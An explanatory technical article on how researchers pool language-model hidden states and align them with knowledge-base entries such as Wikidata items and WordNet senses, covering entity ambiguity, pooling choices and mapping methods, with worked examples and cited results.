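# Matching context-dependent token vectors to fixed knowledge-base entities

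## Why does a token's vector not match a knowledge-base entry?

Language models and knowledge bases both hold information about the world, but they divide it up differently. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It computes a new vector, or list of numbers, each time a word occurs. A knowledge base is a database of facts in which each person, place or concept has a single entry. To find out what a model has learned about a country, for example, researchers often try to match the model's vectors to the country's entry. The match is rarely one to one. Several entries can share a name, most entries have several names, and the vector for a name changes with the words around it even when the name still refers to the same thing.

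### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside models, that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and each layer then modifies that vector in turn. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The smaller Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. A four-token name therefore has 132 vectors in that model, counting the starting ones, and the model doesn't mark any one of them as the vector for the name.

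Context enters a token's vector through attention, the part of a layer that lets one position in the text use information from others. In models that generate text, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. If a text opens with the word "Georgia", the hidden states at that word are therefore identical whether the sentence goes on to mention Tbilisi or Atlanta, and no method can recover from them which Georgia the writer meant.

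Earlier systems gave each word a static embedding, a single vector that stays the same in every context. All the senses of a word then had to share that vector, a problem that Ethayarajh (2019) describes in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*. A contextual embedding is a hidden state that researchers use to represent a word as it occurs in one particular text. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and ignores their lengths:

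$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Ethayarajh collected sentences that share a word, such as one about a "panda dog" running on a road and one about a dog trying to get bacon off its back, and averaged the cosine similarity between the word's vectors. If context had no effect, the average would be 1. It was lower in three early models (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2), and the words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have a range of meanings. Their vectors vary because their contexts do, so a model does not simply have one vector for each of a short list of meanings. A researcher therefore can't use the easiest kind of matching, which would be to look up the vector for a meaning and pair it with an entry.

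### Entries and senses

*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a set of entities, a set of relation types, and triples $(s, r, o)$ in which the relation $r$ connects a subject entity $s$ to an object entity $o$. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, is a large public example. It identifies each item by the letter Q followed by a number. *Wikidata in brief* (Lih, 2018) uses the entry for Marie Curie as an example. Her identifier is Q7186, her aliases include "Maria Skłodowska-Curie", and the triple (Q7186, P101, Q2329) means "Marie Curie, field of work, chemistry".

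Names in Wikidata need not be unique. It has one item called "Elvis Presley" for the singer and another for his self-titled album. Georgia is also ambiguous, and the online catalogue Inventaire, which files works under Wikidata subjects, lists the country as Q230 and the US state as Q1428. These identifiers distinguish the two even when the name doesn't. A hidden state has no such identifier, and "Q230" does not resemble a list of 4,096 numbers, so a researcher has to build a mapping between them before they can be compared.

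For ordinary words, the closest equivalent to an entry is a sense in WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University. WordNet groups nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, each representing "one underlying lexical concept" (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993, *Introduction to WordNet*). A word with several meanings belongs to several sets. "Trunk", for example, appears separately as part of a car, part of a tree, a torso and an elephant's nose.

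Linguists distinguish homonymy, where one spelling has unrelated meanings, as in river bank and savings bank, from polysemy, where the meanings are related. "Trunk" is closer to polysemy, although many authors use that term for both. A name like "Georgia" differs from both cases because it picks out an individual, while a word sense can apply to any number of things. Someone with perfect English may still not know which Michael Jordan a writer means.

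A token's vector could be close to the right WordNet sense and still not single out any entity. In "the bank raised its rates", the sense of "bank" is clear, but the bank's identity is unknown. The line between senses and entities is sometimes blurry. "Oxford" can mean the city or the university, which are related much as two senses of a word might be, but a knowledge base gives them separate entries.

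### Measuring ambiguity and variability

A mention is a stretch of text that refers to an entity. Mentions and entities have a many-to-many relation. "Georgia" can refer to a country or a US state, which is an example of mention ambiguity. New Zealand's Māori All Blacks also go by "NZ Maori", "New Zealand Maori Rugby" and "New Zealand Māori rugby union team", which is an example of mention variability. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) defines both properties numerically to test how well models keep entities apart in their hidden states.

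Their measure of ambiguity is entropy. Suppose a mention can refer to $N$ entities, and let $p_i$ be the share of its occurrences that refer to entity $i$. Then

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A mention that always refers to the same entity has an entropy of 0. If it refers to two entities equally often, $H = 0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 1 = 1$ bit. If the split is 90 to 10, the entropy is lower, $H \approx 0.9\times 0.152 + 0.1\times 3.322 \approx 0.47$ bits, because guessing the more common entity would usually be right. The last two rows below apply the formula to counts that Sakata and colleagues give from their dataset.

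| Mention | What it refers to | Ambiguity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% one entity, 50% another | 1.00 |
| Uneven split | 90% one entity, 10% another | 0.47 |
| "Ohio" | the state 198 times, the Ohio River 12 times | 0.32 |
| "Oxford" | the city 26 times, the university 13, Oxford in Mississippi 6, a UK parliamentary constituency 6 | 1.72 |

Entropy describes a name across a whole collection of texts, not how hard any one occurrence is to resolve. "Georgia" could have an entropy of one bit even if every sentence in the collection makes the reference obvious. Entropy also depends on the collection, and for "Georgia" it would presumably be near zero in an archive of Atlanta newspapers.

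Variability is the average difference in spelling between an entity's names. It starts from the Levenshtein distance $L$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing by the length of the longer string keeps the result between 0 and 1. For an entity with a set of names $M$, the score averages this over all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{|M|(|M|-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{L(m_i,m_j)}{\max(|m_i|,|m_j|)}$$

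Turning "NZ Maori" into "New Zealand Maori Rugby" takes 15 insertions, and the longer name has 23 characters, so that pair contributes 15/23, or about 0.65. The Emmy Awards score lower, with an average of about 0.41 across the ten pairs formed by their five forms in the dataset ("Emmy", "Emmys", "Emmy award", "Emmy awards" and "Emmy Awards").

This distance measures only spelling, which is an imperfect guide to what a model has trouble with. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked the model Pythia-12B for the occupation of Stan Coveleski and got "baseball player". When they used the common misspelling "Stan Covaleski", a normalised distance of only 0.07, the model answered "actor". The measure is also of little use for mentions that are not names. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training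 data, treats "Donald Trump", "the 47th president" and "he" as possible mentions of one man. The distance from "he" to almost any full name is close to the maximum, whether or not "he" refers to that person.

### Tools for reading hidden states

Much of the evidence about what hidden states contain comes from four techniques.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, such as whether "Georgia" in a given sentence is the country. It multiplies each number in the state $x$ by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives this probability as $P(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(xW)$, where $W$ holds the weights and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers assume that if such a simple classifier succeeds, the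 information must already have been in the state.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one stands for, usually by looking at the texts in which it is active.

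The logit lens takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final layer into a prediction, which produces a ranked list of tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in 2020. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the list for the layer-20 state at "Tower" has "France" first and "Paris" third. Such a list shows some of the information in a state, but the model may not use that information, and information it does use may never appear near the top.

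Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. A researcher copies the state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. When Lincroft and colleagues copied that "Tower" state into a prompt about the Colosseum, at the same layer, the model's predicted city changed from Rome to Paris.

### What researchers want the mapping for

One purpose is to test factual knowledge. Safavi and Koutra describe a common method, which turns a triple from a knowledge base into a sentence, removes the object and checks whether the model ranks the right word highly for the gap. The score is meaningful only if the model's answer and the expected answer are about the same entity. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Georgia?", split evenly between Atlanta and Tbilisi, as the table shows.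 Every answer is correct for one of the two Georgias, but a marking scheme that listed only Tbilisi would count the five Atlanta answers as errors.

Variability also distorts such tests, but less visibly. Nishida and colleagues took facts from Wikidata and varied only the subject's name, using alternative titles that redirect to the subject's Wikipedia article. Across 13 models, the answers often changed between right and wrong. Changes of punctuation or accents had the least effect, while aliases and abbreviations had more. Pythia-12B identified David Guetta as a DJ but called him an actor when given his pseudonym, Jack Back. Conversely, it gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one when he was called "Pepillo II". A wrong answer under the standard name therefore does not show that the model lacks the fact.

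*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025), however, found no significant effect from varying the subject's name, and concluded that the fluency of the prompt mattered more. The two results may be compatible, because an average score can stay level while individual answers flip in both directions, as they did for Guetta and García Castro. Such flips may be tolerable when comparing two models' overall scores, but they are a serious problem when checking whether a model knows a particular fact.

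Researchers also want to edit what a model has stored, so they need to know where it stores information about an entity. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Kevin Meng and colleagues, 2022), which Sakata and colleagues cite, used activation patching and found this information in early layers, at the last token of the entity's name. An edit to a fact about Guetta should also hold for Jack Back, and an edit to a fact about the country Georgia should not change facts about the US state.

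The same requirement applies to monitoring, where a detector checks hidden states for signs that a model is processing some concept. A detector for a dangerous chemical would have to trigger on the trade name and the formula as well as the common name, and not trigger when one of those names refers to something harmless.

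## How is one vector made from many tokens and many contexts?

To match a name with a single knowledge-base entry, a researcher usually has to combine the name's many hidden states into one vector, which is called pooling. A Stanford course handout illustrates this with four sentences containing "kitten", which the early model BERT splits into the tokens "kit" and "ten". The smaller version of BERT gives each token a starting vector and one more from each of its 12 layers, so two tokens in four sentences produce 2 × 4 × 13 = 104 vectors. The researcher has to choose separately how to combine the tokens, the contexts and the layers.

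### The three choices

Let $h_{c,t}^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state of token $t$ in text $c$ after layer $\ell$, and suppose that a name occupies positions $a$ to $b$. For the tokens, most researchers take either the last state or the mean of all of them:

$$m_c^{(\ell)}=h_{c,b}^{(\ell)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad m_c^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{b-a+1}\sum_{t=a}^{b}h_{c,t}^{(\ell)}$$

The result represents one occurrence of the name. Averaging over $n$ texts gives a vector for the name in general:

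$$m^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}m_c^{(\ell)}$$

This is still the vector for one layer. A further average can run from the starting vectors, which count as layer 0, up to some layer $k$:

$$m=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{k}m^{(\ell)}$$

Many researchers skip the second and third steps. For example, someone who wants to know which Georgia a particular sentence refers to has no reason to average over other sentences.

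### Averaging over contexts and layers

One early reason for pooling contexts was to study models like BERT with methods built for static embeddings, which need a single vector per word. To get that vector, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared giving the model the word alone with averaging the word's vectors across Wikipedia sentences that contain it. They scored both methods against human ratings of word similarity. A score of 1 means that cosine similarities rank the word pairs in the same order as people do, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

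Averaging a word's vectors over sentences worked much better than encoding the word alone, and more sentences helped. On SimLex-999, a list of 999 word pairs, the best layer of the smaller BERT scored 0.457 with 10,000 sentences, 0.501 with 100,000 and 0.513 with a million. These totals cover 2,005 words, so 100,000 sentences is about 50 per word. Word2Vec, a widely used set of static embeddings, scored 0.442. Taking the mean worked better than taking the largest or smallest value in each position of the vector, both for combining tokens and for combining contexts.

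More contexts might help by averaging out the effects of individual sentences. Suppose that each vector for a word is the sum of a fixed part and a part that depends on the sentence. If the sentence-dependent parts are independent and average to zero, the variance of their mean over $n$ contexts shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the fixed part remains. This could explain why, in the 24-layer version of BERT, the best layer on SimLex-999 was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences but layer 15 with a million. The later layers may hold useful information that a small sample cannot separate from the effects of context.

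Bommasani and colleagues did not determine what information the average loses. The loss could be large, since Ethayarajh found that a single static vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings.

A broader comparison came from Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*. They defined 24 configurations by combining four choices:

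- a BERT model for one language or for 104 languages
- the word alone or in several contexts
- three ways of treating the special marker tokens that BERT adds to a text
- one layer or an average over layers.

The tests covered six languages and five tasks, such as rating similarity, solving analogies and finding translations. Vectors made from words in context again did better than vectors made from words alone, but using 100 contexts was only slightly better than using 10. Bommasani and colleagues' results on SimLex-999 also level off, rising by only 0.013 with the last tenfold increase in contexts.

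Averaging over layers also helped, provided that the average was limited to the lower layers. For words encoded alone, averaging layers 0 to 6 scored 0.561 on similarity, while averaging the top six layers scored 0.218. No single layer matched the best average. The best cut-off varied by task, so a researcher can't assume that settings from one task suit another. As Vulić and colleagues included higher layers, scores for English analogies kept rising, while those for English similarity slowly fell.

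Static vectors can also come from training instead of averaging. Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, gave each word $w$ a vector $u_w$ and adjusted it over a corpus of about 54 million sentences. For each sentence that contains $w$, they took $E$, the mean of the model's contextual embeddings for the sentence, and reduced the loss

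$$\ell(u_w\cdot E)+\sum_{w'\in N}\ell(-u_{w'}\cdot E),\qquad \ell(x)=\log(1+e^{-x})$$

where $N$ is a sample of other words. The first term is small when $u_w$ points in a similar direction to $E$, and the second is small when the vectors of the sampled words do not. Training thus pulls a word's vector towards the sentences in which the word occurs and pushes it away from others.

With BERT as the source, the trained static vectors had a mean score of 0.60 on five similarity tests, compared with 0.54 for plain averaging. Scores for plain averaging also tended to level off as the corpus grew. On six sentence-classification tasks, however, classifiers that used the trained vectors had a mean accuracy of about 80%, compared with 86% for BERT itself after further training on each task.

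With newer systems, a short prompt can sometimes replace averaging a word's vectors over sentences from a corpus. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Voyage AI's voyage-3 scored −0.07 on SimLex-999 when it received bare words, so its similarities were almost unrelated to human ratings. The score rose to 0.59 when each word followed the phrase "Represent the semantic concept:". Adding a prompt takes much less computation than averaging over hundreds of sentences, but an ambiguous word still gets only one vector.

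### What the average hides

The argument for using more contexts treats the differences between them as noise. For an ambiguous word, some of those differences are differences in meaning. Suppose that a corpus contains 100 uses of "bank" and, for simplicity, that vectors have only two dimensions. The 70 financial uses all lie at (1, 0) and the 30 river uses at (0, 1). The mean is (0.7, 0.3), which has length $\sqrt{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.76$. Its cosine similarities with the two senses are

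$$\frac{0.7}{0.76}\approx 0.92\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.3}{0.76}\approx 0.39$$

Each use of the word has a cosine of 1 with its own sense and 0 with the other, so the mean matches no use. The mean's cosines with the two senses, 0.92 and 0.39, come from the 70 to 30 split in the corpus. A river ecology corpus with the opposite split would reverse them, even with the same model. Collecting more text with the same split would not help, because 7,000 financial uses and 3,000 river uses have the same mean as a smaller sample in that ratio.

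If a word's uses are split evenly between two senses with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each sense. A word with just one meaning whose every use lay at (0.5, 0.5) would have the same average. A researcher therefore can't tell from the averaged vector whether a word is ambiguous or has an intermediate meaning.

Names have the same problem. If the vectors for "Ohio" in the dataset of Sakata and colleagues formed two groups at right angles, 198 for the state and 12 for the river, their mean would have a cosine of 0.998 with the state and 0.06 with the river. The groups would probably overlap in a real model, but the mean would still represent the river poorly.

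*World Properties without World Models* (2026), a study of what researchers can decode from word vectors, points out that averaged word vectors cannot separate people or places that share a name. It therefore includes a second kind of static vector, from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a vector for each Wikipedia article. Each article's vector is trained to predict the words around links to that article, so the country of Georgia and the US state get different vectors.

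Contextual embeddings allow a similar solution: averaging only over mentions of the same entity. This requires labels showing which entity each mention refers to. Wikipedia's editors supply these labels when they add links, but most other text has to be disambiguated first.

### Does the last token contain the whole name?

A model that generates text can't use later tokens when processing earlier ones, so only the last token of a name can draw on all the others. Many studies therefore use the last token alone, including Sakata and colleagues' work and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which examines how models represent word forms. To include the words after the name as well, Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and took the state from the second copy. The state at "Georgia" can then reflect a mention of Tbilisi later in the sentence.

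Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name can be recovered from the hidden state at its last token. They took news sentences with labelled names and extracted the hidden state at the last token of each name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower". They then fed this state back into the model in place of a token's starting vector, along with a second vector that they call a task vector. They trained only the task vector, to make the model write out the name. Each layer had one task vector for all names, so the information about which name to write had to come from the hidden state.

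In one version of the test, the model received only the extracted state and the task vector. The best models (Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3) reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and states from the middle layers worked best. In the other version, the model also received the original text, which it could copy from, and Phi-2 got 93% right.

The gap between 65% and 93% suggests that the last token often holds only part of the name. One vector probably has enough room for the full name. Morand and colleagues found that, for almost any name of reasonable length, they could construct a vector from which the model would write that name. They suggest that models have little need to store the full name in one state, because attention gives later tokens access to the earlier text.

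The 65% score measures whether names match, and is a weaker measure of whether entities match. For example, the test marked Phi-2 wrong for writing "Yangon" when the original was "Rangoon", another name for the same city. Conversely, "Georgia" would count as correct even if the hidden state contained nothing about which Georgia the text meant. Other errors named a different but related entity, as when "Roberto Mancini" came out as "Carlo Mazzone", another figure in Italian football.

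To check whether the model could recover any recent tokens in this way, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with arbitrary three-token sequences and trained new task vectors. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these sequences without the text and at most 19% with it. They conclude that models have specific mechanisms for representing entities.

I think the second figure is the stronger evidence, because copying three tokens from a text does not depend on having seen them together before. The first figure may partly reflect familiarity, since names recur in training data and most arbitrary sequences do not. A name's frequency in the Pile, a large collection of training text, affected recovery more than its length in tokens. A test with common phrases that aren't names, such as "as a matter of fact", would help separate the two explanations. Morand and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism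 might extend to other meaningful units.

### Why averaging the tokens helps with names but not with facts

Morand and colleagues next replaced the last token's state with the mean over all tokens of the name, using Phi-2. This improved recovery of the name. At layer 0, exact matches without the text rose from 33% to 51%. A layer-0 vector has no information about neighbouring tokens, so the last one identifies only the final fragment of the name. The mean includes every fragment but not their order, and in one case the model turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". Last-token states from the middle layers reached up to 64%, so they must contain more than a mixture of fragments.

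Facts about the entity showed the opposite pattern, with last-token states doing better than averaged states. Morand and colleagues took landmarks whose countries the model could already name and used 50 examples to train a linear map, $Wz+b$, from a landmark's vector $z$ to its country's vector. The model then wrote out the country's name from the result. This gave the right country 74% of the time with last-token states and less often with averaged states. Other relations gave similar results.

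Morand and colleagues do not settle why, but the order in which the model processes tokens is a likely reason. Phi-2's states at "Eif" and "fel" come before the name is complete. They carry its spelling, which is useful for writing the name out again, but they are less likely to contain information about the whole landmark. Averaging three tokens cuts the last one's weight to a third, so information that only the last token contains becomes harder to read.

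They also passed each state through a linear layer they had trained to improve name recovery. This worked, but it too made the country harder to recover. This makes sense because the training didn't reward the layer for keeping other information. Making a name easier to recover from a vector can therefore remove some of what the model has learned about the entity it names.

### The Entity Lens

A task vector can be applied to any token, including tokens outside names. Morand and colleagues call this method the Entity Lens. It extends the logit lens, which can show at most a fragment of a longer name. For the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the Entity Lens produced "Paris" from a late-layer state at "Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" from the final layer at "landmark". In the final layer at "iconic", it produced "Eiffel Tower's iconic", while the logit lens showed only "E". Neither "Paris"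 nor "Eiffel Tower" occurs in the phrase, which makes the method promising for descriptions such as "the 47th president", which share no words with the person's name.

The task vectors were trained only on names, so the lens tends to produce a name even when the token doesn't refer to anything. For example, it produced "U.S. News & World Report" from the starting vector of "The". It also gives only one answer, without ranking alternatives.

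The version that includes the original text can also take its answer from that text instead of from the vector. In "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", it correctly gives "Mandelbrot" at "latter", but it also gives "Mandelbrot" for the starting vector of the comma, which contains nothing about either man. The name must have come from the surrounding text in that case, and it may have at "latter" too. The version without the text is therefore better evidence of what a state contains.

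A later method, Concept Lens, does return a ranked list. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested it in five models, using 2,400 prompts per model that only hinted at the target concept. A simpler method that chose from a fixed list put the target in its top ten for only 20% to 24% of prompts, largely because the list included only about a quarter of the targets. Concept Lens needs no such list and did better in every model.

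### Choosing a pooling method

The last token is a riskier choice for passages longer than a name, because the model uses the state there to predict what comes next, which may have little to do with the passage as a whole. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tried to find the step where an AI agent made a mistake. On one test with Qwen3.5-9B, averaging over each step's tokens found the right step 39% of the time, compared with 29% for the last token. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found last-token results unstable for descriptions of colours, while the mean and the maximum gave similar results.

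The advantage of mean pooling over the last token can also be small. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods on 17 properties of passages, such as academic tone, in three models. Each score is the probability that a linear probe ranks a passage with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Mean pooling scored 0.770 and the last token 0.764, though the last token's scores varied more between models. Most of these passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about names of three or four tokens.

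Even the state at a name's last token may include information about other entities. *Slot Machines* (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and found that a single token position can represent several entities at once. If a probe decodes "brave" from the state at one character's name, the trait might belong to a character who appeared earlier. A researcher can test this by changing the earlier character's description and checking whether the probe's output changes.

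The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of question. Its advice on a word's general meaning is based mostly on BERT and similar models, and its contrast between names and facts is based on Phi-2 alone.

| Question | Tokens | Contexts | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the name be recovered from the vector? | Mean | One | A middle layer |
| Does the vector hold facts about the entity? | Last | One | Test each separately |
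| Which entity does this mention refer to? | Last, with the text given twice | One | Test each separately |
| What does the word mean in general? | Mean | Mean of ten or more | Mean of the lower layers |
| What is typical of mentions of one entity? | Last | Mean over mentions labelled with that entity | Test each separately |
| What is a passage about? | Mean | One | Test each separately |

When it is unclear whether to use the last token or the mean, comparing them takes little extra compute, because a single run of the model produces the states for both.

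## How are contextual vectors tied to fixed reference vectors?

Pooling gives one vector per name, but each model has its own coordinate system. The cosine similarity between BERT's vector for Georgia and Wikipedia2Vec's vector for Georgia is meaningless, because the first coordinate of one has no particular relation to the first coordinate of the other. Researchers therefore choose items that have a vector in both spaces and fit a map from one space to the other. They then use the map to compare new occurrences with anchors, which are fixed reference vectors for words, senses or entities. If the anchors come from the model's own hidden states, researchers don't need the map.

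### Fitting the map

Let $x_i$ be the model's vector for item $i$ and $y_i$ its anchor in the other space. Most researchers use a linear map, which multiplies each vector by a matrix $W$. The least-squares form chooses the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

$$\min_W\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

The orthogonal form, also called Procrustes alignment, minimises the same sum but allows only rotations and reflections ($W^\top W=I$), which preserve lengths and angles. The exact solution is $W=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $YX^\top$, and the matching columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the paired vectors.

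For example, suppose that a two-dimensional model has "Tbilisi" at (1, 0) and "Atlanta" at (0, 1), and that their anchors are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The two solutions are

$$W_{\text{least squares}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_{\text{orthogonal}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The least-squares map takes both cities' vectors exactly to their anchors. The orthogonal map is a quarter turn, which points Tbilisi's vector in the same direction as its anchor but leaves it only half as long.

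An occurrence of "Georgia" at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 with Tbilisi and 0.6 with Atlanta. After the quarter turn, its cosines with the two anchors are still 0.8 and 0.6. The least-squares map moves it to (−0.6, 1.6), which changes the cosines to 0.94 and 0.35. The occurrence now looks much more like a mention of the country, but only because the map stretched the space.

Orthogonal maps have stricter requirements. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that both spaces must have the same number of dimensions and be linearly related. Either kind of map needs some matched pairs, which researchers can take from a dictionary or infer from the data. A rotation also can't correct differences in length. *StateBridge* (2026), a method for passing hidden states between AI agents, found that final-layer states in the model Qwen3-4B are about 140 times as long as its input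 vectors. This difference doesn't affect cosine similarity, but it does affect a model that receives the vectors as input, so the method adjusts their lengths after rotating them.

### Averages of a word's contexts

Early work on anchors for contextual embeddings came from translation. A dictionary can pair the English "bear" with the Spanish "oso", but it can't pair their contextual embeddings, because each word has many that vary with context. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment of Contextual Word Embeddings, with Applications to Zero-shot Dependency Parsing*, Schuster, Ram and colleagues (2019) averaged each word's ELMo vectors to get its anchor. They fitted an orthogonal map between the anchors of two languages, then applied it to the vectors of individual occurrences.

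This relies on occurrences lying close to their word's average, or anchor. The mean cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) was 0.18 between an occurrence and its anchor, and 0.85 between the anchors of different words. For a list of 250 English homonyms, the mean distance to the anchor was only slightly higher, at 0.21. Even so, the occurrences of "bear" formed two groups. After alignment, one lay near "oso" (the animal) and the other near "tener" (to have). An orthogonal map can't move vectors further apart, so ELMo must already have separated the two meanings.

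Across six languages, the correct English translation was among the five nearest words 79% of the time. Schuster and colleagues also trained a parser, a program that identifies grammatical relations, and tested it on languages with no annotated sentences in its training data. It attached an average of 77.3% of words correctly, compared with 70.5% for the best earlier system. Using the anchors instead of the contextual embeddings gave 73.1%, so context added about four points.

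Later work gave ambiguous words more than one anchor. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Dependency Parsing through Contextual Embedding Transformation* (2021) split word anchors into sense anchors, which always gave better parsing scores. In *ADE* (2026), which builds each word's vector from several learned anchors, adding anchors helped when context set their weights but brought no consistent gain when the weights were fixed.

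### Static vectors

Anchors can also correct contextual embeddings within one language. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2020), in *Towards Better Context-aware Lexical Semantics*, averaged the contextual embeddings of 200,000 words in BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet. They then rotated a set of static embeddings, such as FastText, to match these averages. If $s_i$ is a word's average and $Wt_i$ its rotated static vector, the next step fits an unconstrained map $M$ that takes the average to the midpoint of the two:

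$$\min_M\sum_i\left\lVert Ms_i-\tfrac12(s_i+Wt_i)\right\rVert^2$$

Finally, they applied $M$ to every occurrence. On tests that compare uses of the same word, static vectors improved the results in 24 of 27 combinations, though the gains were modest. With FastText, for example, the correlation between RoBERTa's similarities and human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

The map seems to help by reducing variation unrelated to meaning. The cosine between two occurrences of "daughter" rose from 0.48 to 0.67 after the adjustment. In a set of sentence pairs, the mean cosine rose from 0.606 to 0.651 when the word had the same meaning in both sentences, but only from 0.426 to 0.433 when the meanings differed.

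Some of the improvement came from FastText's information about how words relate. When Liu and colleagues tested only RoBERTa's averaged vectors, which reflect no particular context, the correlation with ratings of different words rose from 0.60 to 0.65. The adjusted vectors may be more useful, but they are poor evidence of what RoBERTa learned.

### Sense vectors

A method called LMMS, introduced in *Language Modelling Makes Sense* (2019), builds an anchor for each of the roughly 207,000 word senses in WordNet, taking that list of senses as given. The anchors come from the same model as the occurrences, so the method needs no map. Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2022), in *LMMS Reloaded*, describe the steps:

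1. For a sense with annotated examples, average the contextual embeddings of the word in those examples.
2. For a sense without examples, average the vectors of its synonyms. If there are none, use senses under the same more general concept, and failing that, senses in the same broad category.
3. Combine the result with a vector for the sense's dictionary definition.

The second step can give several senses the same vector, and the definitions help separate them. A new occurrence receives the sense whose anchor has the highest cosine similarity to its vector.

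With BERT, the 2019 version scored 75.4% on a standard set of tests, compared with 64.8% for always choosing a word's most frequent sense. A classifier trained specifically for the task later reached 82.0%. In these tests, the method chose only among the word's listed senses. When Loureiro and colleagues let it choose among all the senses in WordNet, the score for the larger BERT model, in a version without definitions, fell from 74.2% to 60.0%. The short list of candidates therefore accounts for a good part of the method's success.

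### Entity vectors as model inputs

An entity vector can also go directly into a language model as if it were a token's vector. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) did this in *E-BERT* with Wikipedia2Vec, which has vectors for both words and Wikipedia articles. BERT has input vectors for words but none for entities, so they fitted a least-squares map from Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors to BERT's, using the words that both vocabularies contain. They then applied the map to the vectors of 2.7 million entities, without changing BERT.

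In the main test, the model filled gaps in sentences such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ...". BERT got 29.2% right, and E-BERT, which adds the entity's vector before its name, got 36.2%. Many of the answers were easy to guess from the name. BERT gave Italian as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, while E-BERT gave French. After Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answers could be guessed this way, BERT's score fell to 20.2% and E-BERT's to 31.1%. A version of E-BERT that replaces the name with the entity vector barely changed, scoring 29.1% before the removal and 28.2% after.

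Another experiment tested whether the map mattered by having BERT choose Wikipedia entries for names in news articles. Before any training on this task, BERT scored 31.5% with mapped vectors and 2.3% with unmapped ones.

The method requires someone to identify the entity before looking up its vector. For the gap-filling test, Poerner and colleagues searched Wikidata for the name and took the match with the lowest identifier. This rule would match "Georgia" to the country even in sentences about the US state, because the country's identifier is lower.

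In *ConceptFormer*, Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto (2025) replaced the linear map with a small neural network that converts an entity's neighbours in Wikidata into between 1 and 20 vectors. These vectors go into the model's input after the entity's name. They trained the network to help the smallest version of GPT-2 predict the end of a factual sentence, while leaving GPT-2 unchanged. They counted a prediction as correct if each token of the answer was among the model's top ten.

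| Input to GPT-2 | Wikipedia sentences | Synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| Sentence and Wikidata facts as text | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Sentence and 15 ConceptFormer vectors | 72.5% | 38.2% |

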